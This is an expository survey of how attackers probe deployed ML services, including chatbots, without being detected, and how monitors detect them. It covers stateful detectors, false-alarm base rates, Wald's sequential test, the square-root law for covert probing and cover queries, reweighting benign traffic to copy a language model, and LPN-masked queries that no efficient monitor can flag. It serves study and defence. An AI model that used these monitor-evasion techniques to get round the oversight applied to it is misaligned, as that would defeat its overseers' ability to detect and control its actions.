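# How attackers probe a deployed system without being detected, and how defenders detect them

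## What a probing attacker needs and what a monitor can see

Probing means learning how a system behaves by sending it inputs and studying its responses. The usual targets are machine-learning models that run as a service, such as spam filters, classifiers that screen uploaded photographs, malware scanners and chatbots. Their owners keep the internals private, so an outsider who wants to fool or copy such a model has little to work with except its responses. But the owner also receives every probe (also called a query) and can log it with the response and the account that sent it. A monitor is any test the owner runs on those records to decide whether to raise an alarm.

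Most inputs come from people with no hostile purpose. The theory treats this benign traffic as draws from a probability distribution, in which some inputs are common, others are rare, and the proportions are stable enough for the owner to learn. Real traffic is less stable, since a news event or a large new customer can change the mix overnight. Under this simplification, an attacker looks ordinary to the extent that the probes could have come from the same distribution. This is difficult because the most instructive probes are usually ones that ordinary users would hardly ever send.

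### The attacker's position and aims

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about either and typically has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and receive predictions through the same interface as other users.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a setting in which users must register before they can query the system. An attacker can register any number of accounts, but each one requires a resource such as a valid phone number or credit card, and the owner closes an account as soon as the monitor detects an attack from it. A monitor can therefore be worth having even if attacks remain possible, as long as an attack uses up more accounts than its result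 is worth. For this reason, the paper counts how many times an attack is detected before it succeeds.

The best-studied aim is evasion, which means getting a particular input misclassified. For example, an attacker starts with a photograph that a filter rejects and looks for a slightly altered version, called an adversarial example, that the filter accepts. Another aim is model extraction, which means building a copy of the model from its answers to chosen queries. An attacker attempting evasion needs to know how the model behaves near one input, but a useful copy has to match the model over the whole range of inputs that matter, so extraction queries tend to be spread widely.

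The third aim is to push something a model steers, such as a robot or a vehicle, off course. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who falsifies a controller's observations, step after step, so that it acts badly. The altered inputs cause the damage directly, and the attacker has to keep sending them to keep the robot or vehicle off course.

### What gives a probe away

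A monitor can sometimes detect a probe from a single input, such as an image with noise that no camera produces or a text ending in a string that nobody would type. A monitor that judges each input alone is a stateless detector. Other probes are suspicious only when seen together, as when an account submits four hundred near-copies of the same photograph. Detecting these requires a stateful detector, which keeps a record of earlier inputs and compares each new one with them.

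A monitor can also watch for queries that the system rejects, which requires no theory of what suspicious traffic looks like. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) defines a flagged query as one that the target model labels as bad and filters out. An accepted upload has almost no consequences for the sender, but a blocked one counts against the account, and enough of them can lead to throttling or suspension. The definition depends on the model's decision, even when that decision is wrong. A puppy picture that the filter blocks by mistake is a flagged query, while a forbidden picture that gets through is not.

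Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, compare this with failed logins, which systems routinely count and limit. They criticize evasion research for long allowing attackers unlimited guesses at an unmonitored model. They ran a black-box attack, which used the model's confidence scores, 100 times against a small image classifier. Without a monitor, it succeeded every time. They then added a crude stateful detector that compared each new image with the previous 50, pixel by pixel, and raised an alarm if any was nearly identical. With the detector, the attack succeeded before the alarm in 34 of 100 runs. The attack was not designed to avoid detection, so this result shows how conspicuous ordinary attack methods are, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it.

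Much of the literature uses "stealthy" in a different sense, to describe an alteration too small for a person looking at the image to notice. This limits how far one input may move from its original, whereas stealth towards a statistical monitor limits how far the attacker's inputs, taken together, may depart from benign traffic. An attacker can easily achieve one without the other. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues applied a test for whether two batches of data come from the same source to handwritten digits, Android apps and medical records. Batches of about 50 altered inputs were often enough for confident detection, even though the methods that made them keep the alterations small. However, the test could not judge a single input, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later attacks, which search harder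 for their alterations, evaded their approach. Conversely, an attacker can replace an input with a completely different but ordinary one. The change is large, but a monitor that sees only the replacement would detect nothing unusual.

### Why probing leaves a trace

The number of probes an attack needs depends heavily on how much each response reveals. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adopts the strictest setting, in which the attacker receives a hard-label response, meaning the name of the winning class without a confidence score. Probes that stay well inside one class all return the same label, so the attacker has to look for information at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the label changes.

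Suppose the attacker has one picture that the filter blocks and another that it allows. The attacker submits a blend halfway between them and learns from the filter's response which half of the line between the pictures contains the boundary between blocked and allowed. After ten such halvings, the attacker has located the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures (2^10 = 1,024). By then, successive probes are almost the same image.

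The point found in this way is usually far from the blocked picture, and the attacker wants one close to it. To find which way the boundary slopes, most of the efficient methods send a batch of small random variations of the current point, note which are blocked, and combine the results into a direction. They take a small step in that direction and search again. Chen and colleagues say attack queries lie so close together because these methods take small steps and sample nearby points.

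The same procedure explains the flagged queries. A yes-or-no answer carries one full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely, so an efficient prober chooses queries that will be blocked about half the time. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing hard-label attacks against a standard image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries landed in the class that the attacker was trying to escape. The attack that needed the fewest queries used a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged. The one that needed the most used 9,731, of which 4,975 were flagged.

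Attackers have become far more economical since the first of these methods, the Boundary Attack, which needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* is blunt about the reason:

 the method wandered along the boundary at random, with no estimate of where to go next. Its successors estimate a direction first, and many of them, according to the same 2026 paper, still need substantial query budgets to do so. NIST puts the number for recent black-box techniques at typically under 1,000. Yuan and colleagues, whose attacker must force one specific wrong label, test budgets from 500 to 5,000. Confidence scores make the work much cheaper: the score-reading attack in the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues needed about 63 queries on average, though against small images and with any wrong label counting as success.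 An attacker limited to hard labels still sends hundreds of near-copies for each altered image, and few ordinary users do anything similar.

Transfer attacks can avoid sending the target a sequence of probing queries. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task, uses full knowledge of that substitute to construct the adversarial example offline, and submits only the finished example to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make related mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept that a monitor of query sequences cannot, by definition, detect such an attack, and propose pairing the monitor with a model trained to resist transferred examples. NIST notes that some attackers do query the target to train the substitute. This probing happens earlier, looks like model extraction, and may consist entirely of ordinary inputs.

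### False alarms and base rates

A monitor could catch every attacker by flagging everything, but false alarms limit how much it can usefully flag. Its false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs, accounts or time periods that it wrongly flags. If a service receives 10 million benign queries a day and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query, the monitor wrongly flags 10,000 queries a day. If one attacker also sends 1,000 probes that day and the monitor catches all of them, only about one flag in eleven points to an attack.

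Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for computer networks. He imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 are hostile (two intrusions of ten records each). Even if the detector catches every hostile record, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only about two thirds of its alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, the share drops to around 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to the alarms. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because there are so many more benign records than hostile ones that most alarms are still false.

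By that standard, the false-positive rates in research papers are high. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of benign images and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. They also noted that some earlier researchers had accepted about 5%.

Counting flags per account helps the defender. If the 10,000 false flags in the example are spread over a million accounts, almost every account has none, while the attacker's 1,000 flags are all on one account. Real false flags are spread less evenly, since a person who uploads a burst of holiday photographs sends many near-copies. The attacker can also divide the probes among colluding accounts, which look separate but belong to one operator. The monitor then has to compare each query with every account's history.

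To check whether such pooling would cause false alarms, Eykholt and colleagues ran a similarity detector over three collections of benign data, the largest containing 117,577 photographs of landmarks. The detector produced no false matches. That is encouraging, but a sample of that size could also show zero errors if the true rate were about 0.0025%, which would mean some 250 false flags a day at 10 million daily queries. Research collections are also tidier than real traffic, in which users resend, crop and retry.

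### How much evidence one observation carries

A monitor that watches for long enough can add up hints that mean little singly. The standard measure of how fast they add up is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average evidence per observation that tells one distribution from another. For an attacker whose inputs follow distribution P, against benign traffic that follows Q, it is

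D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds in favour of an attack by about 2.72.

A fair coin can stand for benign traffic, and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time for the attacker. Each head adds ln(0.55/0.50), or about 0.095 nats, of evidence for the biased coin, and each tail subtracts about 0.105 nats. If the coin is biased, the average is 0.55 × 0.095 − 0.45 × 0.105, or about 0.005 nats per flip, so a single flip is almost useless to the observer. A thousand flips yield about 5 nats on average, which shifts the odds by a factor of nearly 150, although chance can easily move the total by 3 nats in either direction. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the yield falls to about 0.0002 nats per flip, so an attacker who cuts the bias to a fifth cuts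 the evidence to a twenty-fifth.

For two known distributions, the best possible test adds up these logarithms and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the KL divergence as a limit on what any such test can achieve. When it is zero, the monitor can do no better than guess. In their smallest example, a controller receives a report of which of two states a process is in, and the states occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state deceives the controller every time, but this swaps the frequencies of the two reports, which anyone who keeps a tally will notice. Suppose the attacker instead always misreports the rarer state and misreports the more common one half the time. The reports then have the correct frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3, so the divergence is zero and no test on the reports alone can reveal the attack.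 The attacker now deceives the controller in two-thirds of the rounds instead of all of them.

Real monitors fall short of this ideal test. The owner of an image service can only estimate the distribution of benign photographs and does not know the attacker's distribution, so the monitor uses a few measured features, such as the distance to the nearest earlier query. These features can never carry more evidence than the full inputs, and often carry much less. In mimicry, an attacker shapes inputs to resemble benign traffic, and only the measured features have to match.

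## How much can be learned before a statistical test notices

### What matching benign traffic costs

If an attacker's queries match benign traffic completely, a monitor cannot detect them, but the attacker learns no faster than an ordinary user. Suppose a filter scores each picture between 0 and 1, for example by its brightness, and blocks everything above a secret threshold. An attacker can locate the threshold to within one part in 1,000 in about 10 queries by halving the remaining interval each time, as with the blended pictures. Random benign pictures, with scores spread evenly over the range, mostly land too far from the threshold to narrow the interval. After n of them, the gap between the highest allowed score and the lowest blocked one averages about 2/n, so the attacker needs about 2,000 queries to shrink the average gap to a thousandth.

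In passive learning, the learner takes inputs as they come, while in active learning it chooses them. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, use the example of a threshold on a line to explain why this choice matters to someone copying a model. To reduce the share of wrong predictions to ε, a passive learner needs about 1/ε inputs and an active learner about log(1/ε). For a model that weighs d measurements and divides its inputs along a flat boundary, the counts are roughly d/ε and d·log(1/ε), though the smaller count holds only under assumptions about the distribution of inputs. With 100 measurements and an error of one in 1,000, a passive learner needs about 100,000 queries and an active learner about 700, leaving out constant factors. At Amazon's rates, $0.09 bought enough queries to copy most such models.

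Some active learning algorithms construct arbitrary inputs, including ones that benign users never send. Others select inputs from samples of the natural distribution. If an attacker selects real photographs this way, a stateless detector, which examines each query separately, has no basis for flagging them because each photograph is ordinary. But submitting only the photographs closest to the decision boundary changes the overall distribution of queries, and a monitor that examines the whole stream can detect that change.

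The ten-query search distorts them greatly. The owner knows the threshold and can see the queries converge on it. The first lies within 1/2 of it, the second within 1/4, and the tenth within 1/1,024. The probability that a random benign input falls within those distances is at most 1, then 1/2, and so on down to 1/512. The probability that ten benign inputs in a row would do so is therefore at most 2^−45, or one in 35 trillion, which is at least 31 nats of evidence. The attacker can find the threshold without giving the owner any evidence, but that takes one or two thousand queries instead of ten.

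### How long detection takes

Most attackers will want something in between, so it matters how quickly a monitor can detect a small distortion. Abraham Wald worked this out in 1945 for a monitor that knows the distributions of observations from both attackers and benign users. His sequential test adds up the log-likelihood ratio of each observation and raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the false-alarm rate the owner accepts. At 1% the threshold is 4.6 nats, meaning the observations are at least 100 times as likely under the attacker's distribution as under the benign one.

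A short argument shows why this threshold keeps false alarms below 1%. Every sequence that triggers the alarm is at least 100 times as likely under attack as under benign traffic. Under attack, the probabilities of all these sequences cannot add up to more than 1, so under benign traffic they cannot add up to more than 1/100. The evidence from an attacker arrives at an average of D(P‖Q) nats per observation, and so the alarm comes after about

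N ≈ ln(1/α) / D(P‖Q)

observations. The monitor catches the coin that lands heads 55% of the time after about 920 flips on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The formula ignores the small amount by which the last observation pushes the total past the threshold. It also assumes the monitor keeps watching until it raises the alarm. Wald's full version has a second, lower threshold, at which the monitor clears the suspect and stops. If the owner will accept missing 10% of attackers, the average falls from 920 flips to about 760.

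In this test α is the share of benign accounts that the monitor would ever flag, however long it watched them. At 1%, a service with a million accounts would flag 10,000 innocent ones. Lowering the rate to one in a million requires 13.8 nats of evidence instead of 4.6, and detecting the 55% coin then takes about 2,760 flips. Monitoring for three times as long thus makes the false-alarm rate 10,000 times lower, which is an efficient remedy for the base-rate problem that Axelsson described, provided that the assumed benign distribution is correct.

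*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies Wald's formula to groups of accounts that jointly copy a language model. In this analysis, imperfectly imitating benign users multiplies the time a monitor needs to detect the campaign but never makes detection impossible. A practical monitor is slower than the formula predicts because it does not know the attacker's distribution. Khilar's version replaces the exact evidence with a weekly score of how unusual the week looks compared with past benign weeks. The amount of past data limits how extreme this score can be. With 320 past samples, one week adds at most 2.24 nats, so even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to detect at a 1% false-alarm rate.

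The coin example also shows what an attacker gains by slowing down. Suppose the attacker benefits from each head beyond the expected half.

| Share of heads | Evidence per flip (nats) | Average flips until the alarm, at 1% | Extra heads by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 920 | 46 |
| 52.5% | 0.00125 | 3,680 | 92 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 23,000 | 230 |
| 50.5% | 0.00005 | 92,100 | 460 |

If the attacker halves the deviation, detection takes four times as long. The attacker then gains half as much per flip over four times as many flips, so the total gain doubles. Each further doubling takes four times as long as the one before.

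### The square-root law

Evidence falls with the square of the deviation because probabilities have to add up to 1, so any probability the attacker adds to some observations has to come off others. To first order, the evidence from the observations that have become more common cancels the evidence from those that have become rarer, leaving only a second-order remainder.

Suppose the attacker fixes the number of observations, n, in advance and wants to keep the total evidence below B nats. Each flip of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + δ provides about 2δ² nats of evidence. Setting the total, 2nδ², equal to B gives δ = √(B/2n), so the number of extra heads is nδ = √(Bn/2). For B = 4.6 nats, that is 152 extra heads in 10,000 flips and 1,517 in a million. Under this square-root law, a hundred times as many observations allow only ten times the hidden gain. The standard deviation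 of the number of heads from a fair coin also grows with the square root of n, from 50 in 10,000 flips to 500 in a million, so the attacker's total stays within about three standard deviations of the number expected by chance.

An attacker who gives away 4.6 nats has reached the point where an alarm is due. Research on covertness usually sets a stricter condition, that even the best test should do little better than guessing. By Pinsker's inequality, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is at most √(B/2) for any test, where B is the total number of nats given away. To hold that difference to 10 percentage points, the attacker can give away only 0.02 nats in total, which cuts the 152 extra heads to 10.

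The obvious way to keep the deviation small is to bury the probes among cover queries, ordinary-looking queries that serve only to dilute them. Lo and Bloch (2026), in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, bound the evidence that this leaves. If each step is a probe with probability β and an innocent action otherwise, it yields at most β²χ² nats, where

χ² = Σ (Q₁(z) − Q₀(z))² / Q₀(z)

compares how probes (Q₁) and innocent actions (Q₀) appear to the monitor. The value is zero if the two look identical and grows without limit as the probes become things that benign users hardly ever send. An attacker who spreads m probes over n queries gives away at most m²χ²/n. If χ² is 1 and the budget is 0.02 nats, 5,000 queries are enough to hide 10 probes, but 100 probes take 500,000.

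An attacker gets the most probes for a given amount of evidence by spreading them evenly over time. Probing with probability 0.1 for a single step gives the defender as much evidence as probing with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, but the slower schedule yields ten times as many probes on average. Lo and Bloch prove that a constant, low probability is close to the best possible policy in their setting.

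Diluting the ten-query search with benign queries helps little against a monitor that tracks distance to the threshold. The tenth query has to fall in a slice of the range that benign inputs hit about once in 512 times, which makes χ² about 500. Hiding that query alone on a budget of 0.02 nats takes more than 10,000 queries. An attacker who sent only benign inputs would land in the slice sooner, after about 500. Many monitors don't track this distance, and against them the search still takes only 10 queries.

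### Hidden messages and hidden measurements

The square-root law first became prominent in research on hidden communication, where a sender transmits to a receiver while a listener, called the warden, tries to detect whether the sender is transmitting. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves the law for channels with Gaussian noise, such as the hiss of a radio receiver. In n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit on the order of √n hidden bits if they know a minimum level for the warden's noise. Without that knowledge, the number of hidden bits grows more slowly than √n. If the sender attempts a number of bits that grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either the warden is certain to detect the transmission or the receiver keeps making errors.

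Yu, Wei and Luo (2020), in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*, give the formulas behind this. If the signal has θ times the power of the noise, the warden collects

(n/2) · [θ − ln(1+θ)] ≈ nθ²/4

nats in total, while the receiver gets about nθ/(2 ln 2) bits. The evidence depends on θ² and the message on θ, as with the coin. Setting θ to 1/√n holds the evidence at about a quarter of a nat, however long the transmission lasts. The sender can then deliver about 72 bits in 10,000 uses and 720 in a million, and no test can have a detection rate more than about 35 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The choice of 1/√n is a sharp dividing line. If the signal power shrinks more slowly as n grows, detection becomes certain, and if it shrinks faster, the warden ends up guessing.

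The same law applies to steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking files such as photographs. Khilar credits the law to both a 2007 paper by Andrew Ker on hiding a message across a batch of files and the work on radio channels.

A prober usually wants to learn something, so covert sensing is a closer parallel to probing than covert communication is. *Fundamental limits of quantum-secure covert optical sensing* (Bash, Gagatsos and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a sensor that shines light on a target to measure a property called its phase, while an adversary tries to tell that light from the background glow. An ordinary sensor can use the same power in each of n light pulses, so its squared error falls as 1/n. A covert sensor has to reduce the power per pulse in proportion to 1/√n, so the total light grows only as √n and the squared error falls as 1/√n. To halve its typical error,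 an ordinary sensor needs four times as many pulses and a covert one needs sixteen times as many.

Better equipment does not change this rate. An ordinary laser with a standard receiver achieves it even if the adversary captures all the light that fails to return and makes any measurement quantum mechanics allows. Entangled light improves the error only by a constant factor. Accepting a higher risk of detection also reduces the error, since doubling the adversary's allowed advantage over guessing halves the squared error.

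Lo and Bloch study a prober who wants to find out as soon as possible that a system has changed. At each step the prober either sends a probe, which gives information about the change, or does something innocent, which gives none. Without probing, the prober can only wait until the change has almost certainly happened. If the change has probability ρ of arriving at each step, and the prober accepts a probability a of announcing it too early, this wait is about ln(1/a)/d steps, where d = −ln(1−ρ). Covert probing shortens the wait only by an amount proportional to √ln(1/a), so the reduction becomes a smaller fraction of the wait as the prober demands more certainty.

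In the paper's numerical example, the change has a 5% chance of arriving at each step, and the evidence budget is 1/24 of a nat, too little for the prober ever to send a probe with certainty. When the prober accepted a 37% risk of announcing the change too early, covert probing shortened the delay by about 10 steps, or 63%. At a risk of about one in a million, it saved about 50 steps, but this was only 16% of the delay. By the paper's formulas, an unmonitored prober could probe at every step and cut that longer delay from roughly 270 steps to about 20. Staying covert therefore removes most of the benefit of active probing in this example, though saving 50 steps may still be worthwhile.

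### The mixture that is hardest to detect

The coin has only two outcomes, so an attacker can deviate in only one way. Queries to a chatbot can differ from benign traffic in topic, wording, length and much else, and an attacker who wants more of the useful ones has to decide how to change the mix. Suppose benign users send useful queries a share p of the time, and the attacker wants a larger share c. Khilar shows that the least detectable choice is to take real benign queries and change only the proportions, sending useful ones more often while keeping every useful query as common relative to other useful queries as it was before, and likewise for the rest. The evidence per query is then

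d(c‖p) = c · ln(c/p) + (1−c) · ln((1−c)/(1−p)).

A monitor gets at least this much information from recording whether each query is useful to the attacker. Any other difference between the attacker's queries and normal ones, such as the phrasing of prompts from a published dataset, gives it more. Reweighted benign queries give it no more, because they differ from normal traffic only in how often useful queries appear.

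When c is close to p, the evidence per query is about (c−p)²/(2p(1−p)), and the square-root law follows as before. In n queries the attacker can send pn useful ones for free, because benign users would have sent as many, plus about

√(2p(1−p) · n · ln(1/α))

more before an alarm is due. Khilar estimated p at 1.48% for mathematics questions in a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and considered a campaign of 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in all. About 291 useful queries are free. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker can add only about 51 more, which would raise the useful share from 1.48% to 1.74%. If the attacker insists on holding the best test to within 10 percentage points of guessing, the extra allowance drops to about three queries.

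Running the campaign for 48 weeks instead of 12 would double the extra allowance to about 103 but quadruple the free allowance to 1,165. Over time, a covert attacker collects little more than any heavy user of the service would have, so the attack becomes mostly passive learning.

These numbers apply to an ideal monitor that has information on which accounts to watch, which queries are useful and how often benign users send them. Such a monitor would need only three or four queries to catch a campaign in which half the queries were useful, because each query would yield 1.4 nats on average. In Khilar's own tests, none of the detectors had such information, and all of them missed a campaign with exactly that mixture. The theory is therefore a much better guide to the best that monitoring could achieve than to what a service can expect from it.

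Khilar also analyses the case where the monitor can recognise each account's type but cannot tell which accounts belong to the attacker. The attacker can then run accounts that behave exactly like benign users with a strong interest in mathematics, and the monitor can detect them only if there are suspiciously many such users. The attacker's allowance again grows with a square root, this time of the number of accounts on the service. Only about 0.25% of accounts in the data were of this type, so a service with 100,000 accounts would have around 250 benign mathematics enthusiasts. The attacker could add about 14 more for twelve weeks before the monitor would be expected to raise an alarm. That number is small because these users are rare. If they made up a tenth of all accounts, the same formula would allow about 92.

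### Where the law fails

All of this assumes that probing changes the traffic in a way the monitor can measure. If the attacker's queries follow exactly the same distribution as benign traffic and still serve the attacker's purpose, no evidence accumulates and the attacker's gain grows in proportion to time. For example, Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker misreports states without changing their frequencies, so it can deceive the controller indefinitely. But a single probe that no benign user could have sent is enough to reveal the attacker, regardless of how much cover traffic accompanies it.

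Perfect matching is easier when some benign users already behave as the attacker wants to. A company that benchmarks a chatbot from several accounts, for example, may send the same questions as a group that is copying it. Khilar bounds the detection rate in this case. Suppose that a benign group with exactly the campaign's behaviour appears in a share π of all weeks, independently of everything else. Any monitor that raises false alarms in at most a share α of benign weeks can then catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks, because both groups trigger alarms at the same rate and every alarm about the benign one is false. If such groups appear in one week out of five, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. If they appear in fewer than 1% of weeks, the bound exceeds 100% and gives the attacker no protection, however exactly the campaign copies them.

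An uncertain baseline also helps the attacker. Wald's formula assumes the benign distribution is known, but a real owner has only an estimate. If the true distribution could be any member of some family, the evidence depends on how far the attacker's queries diverge from the closest member. Suppose the owner in Khilar's example knows only that the share of useful queries in benign traffic is between 1.2% and 1.8%. An attacker who raises the share to 1.8% then leaves no evidence and gains 63 extra queries in twelve weeks. That is only slightly more than the 51 possible with a known baseline, but the gain grows in proportion to time, reaching 252 after 48 weeks, compared with 103 under the square-root law.

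Noise alone does not let a hidden message grow faster than √n. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) give the warden every physically available advantage and let it subtract its best estimate of all public signals before testing what remains. The hidden message still grows as √n. Its size is proportional to the noise left after the subtraction, so if the warden's subtraction errors add as much noise as its receiver does, the sender can hide twice as many bits as it could with perfect subtraction. The law fails only if the warden is unsure how strong the remaining noise is. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude that case from their result, but they cite earlier work in which jammers or unpredictable channel conditions let the hidden message grow in proportion to n.

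They also survey some milder exceptions. A sender who secretly picks one of T possible time slots can hide on the order of √(n log T) bits, because the warden must check every slot and allow for chance fluctuations in all of them. Ignoring constants, even a thousand slots increase the number of hidden bits by a factor of only about 2.6. A sender who can shape what counts as normal behaviour may do much better, sending hidden messages at a constant rate. The equivalent for a prober would be an account that behaves strangely from its first day, so that its later probes match its own history.

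These limits all assume a monitor with unlimited computing time, which can calculate the exact probability of any sequence of queries. No real monitor can do this for photographs or text. Covert learning exploits this limitation by using queries that differ from random ones in ways no efficient test can detect.

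## Queries that no efficient monitor can tell from random ones

### What covert learning requires

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes a hypothetical biologist who wants to model which molecules bind to a certain protein, but works in a laboratory where anyone can watch her experiments. She needs experiments that are informative to her but useless to onlookers. The same mathematics applies to model extraction, where the attacker is the learner and the owner's monitor sees every query and answer.

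The onlookers will always learn something, because they see the answers. Canetti and Karchmer therefore ask that they learn no more than random examples would teach them, meaning inputs drawn at random together with the model's answers. A covert learning algorithm must satisfy two requirements:

- **Completeness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a model whose error is within ε of the best in some chosen family, such as all small decision trees.
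- **Privacy.** An efficient program, the simulator, can produce fake records of queries and answers that no efficient test can tell from the real ones. The simulator receives random examples, but it cannot query the model and does not know which family the learner chose.

A monitor is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Anything an efficient monitor could deduce from the real record, it could also deduce from a fake one that it made itself from random examples. It would therefore raise the alarm about a covert learner at practically the same rate as about a client who sends random inputs.

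The definition is only interesting when a function can be learned from chosen queries but not from random ones. If random examples were enough, the learner could just send random inputs. Canetti and Karchmer knew of no earlier algorithm for learning from chosen queries that prevented someone who watched the queries and answers from learning the function too.

### Learning Parity with Noise

The construction relies on a puzzle called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). Someone holds a secret string of bits, say 1011. A query is another string of the same length, and its 1s pick out positions in the secret. The answer is 1 if the secret has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, the query 1100 picks out the first two positions, where the secret has 10, so the answer is 1. The query 0011 picks out the last two, where the secret has 11, so the answer is 0.

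If every answer is correct, the puzzle is easy, because each answer gives a linear equation in the bits of the secret, and slightly more than n random queries nearly always determine an n-bit secret. If each answer has a small chance of being wrong, solving the equations works only when the batch of answers contains no errors. For a 1,000-bit secret and an error rate of 1/√1,000, or about 3.2%, a batch of 1,000 answers contains about 32 errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 90 trillion.

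The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can recover the secret from random queries and noisy answers. An equivalent version is that no efficient algorithm can even tell the noisy answers from coin flips. Nobody has proved either, but as of 2021 Canetti and Karchmer knew of no efficient attack.

A learner who can choose the queries has a much easier task. For a four-bit secret, the query 1000 requests the first bit, 0100 the second, and so on. If errors in the answers are independent, the learner can repeat each query nine times and take the majority answer, which recovers a 1,000-bit secret in 9,000 queries with a probability of over 99%. However, any monitor would notice these queries, because random strings of that length almost never contain a single 1.

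### How the learner hides a useful query

To disguise such a query, the learner first sends n random strings and keeps the answers. It secretly picks a few of these strings, each with probability 1/√n, and adds them bit by bit, with two 1s making a 0. It then flips each bit of the sum with probability 1/√n, adds the useful query, and sends the result. In symbols, the masked query is

q̂ = Xs ⊕ e ⊕ q,

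where the columns of X are the random strings, s marks the ones the learner picked, e marks the flipped bits, q is the useful query and ⊕ is bit-by-bit addition.

Each bit of Xs ⊕ e is a noisy parity of the secret s, as in the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. Under the LPN assumption, no efficient test can tell these bits from random ones, and they still look random after q is added. An efficient monitor that could pick out masked queries could therefore be used to solve LPN. Knowing the model does not help the monitor, because the learner constructs its queries without looking at any of the model's answers.

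The learner knows s, so it can remove most of the mask. Suppose the secret is again 1011 and the learner wants its first bit, so q is 1000. The learner picks two of its random strings, 0101 and 0011, whose answers were 1 and 0. Their sum is 0110. Flipping the second bit gives 0010, and adding q gives 1010, which the learner sends. The answer is 0. Parities add the same way the strings do, so the learner adds the three answers, 0 + 1 + 0, and gets 1, the correct first bit. The flip did not affect the result because the secret has a 0 in the second position. Flipping the third bit instead would have made the result wrong, because the secret has a 1 there.

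Such errors are frequent. In this construction, the model's secret also has only about √n ones. When n is 1,000, the flips hit about one of those ones on average, and about one of the answers to the picked strings is wrong. An even number of errors cancels out, so each source of error leaves the result intact about 57% of the time. With both sources, a decoded bit is correct about 51% of the time, and Canetti and Karchmer prove that this rate stays above 50.1% for large n. The learner repeats the procedure with fresh masks and takes a majority vote. At this accuracy, recovering the whole secret takes on the order of 100 million queries, compared with 9,000 for a learner who does not hide.

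A monitor with unlimited computing power could easily detect the masked queries. A random 1,000-bit string contains 1,000 bits of randomness, while the learner's picks, flips and choice of query contain only about 415. Each masked query therefore provides at least 585 bits of evidence, or about 400 nats, while Wald's test raises an alarm at only 4.6 nats for a 1% false-alarm rate. The square-root law does not protect the learner here, so the learner's protection depends entirely on the evidence being hard to compute.

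### From parities to decision trees

Few commercial models compute parities, but many are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A tree's size is its number of leaves, the points where it gives an answer. Any function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, and for a small tree, the parities that involve only a few inputs have most of the weight. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the heavily weighted parities using chosen queries. Canetti and Karchmer mask those queries in a similar way and combine many answers statistically, since no single answer can be decoded.

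The noise in the masks limits the method to parities of about log n inputs, which is enough for small trees. The learner outputs a weighted vote of parities instead of a tree, with error at most four times that of the best small tree, plus ε. This version needs a stronger, subexponential form of the LPN assumption, under which recovering the secret takes more than about 2^√n steps even with a similar number of examples.

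The September 2021 text appears to have a gap here. To undo the mask, the learner multiplies each answer by a sign computed from fresh random bits. With the masks the text specifies, that sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, which would erase the signal. Later work treats the result for trees as established, and its conclusions about trees depend on whether this gap can be closed.

### Karchmer's theorem

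Ari Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) uses covert learning to prove a limit on observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and stops them from copying the model. Karchmer proves that, if the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness.

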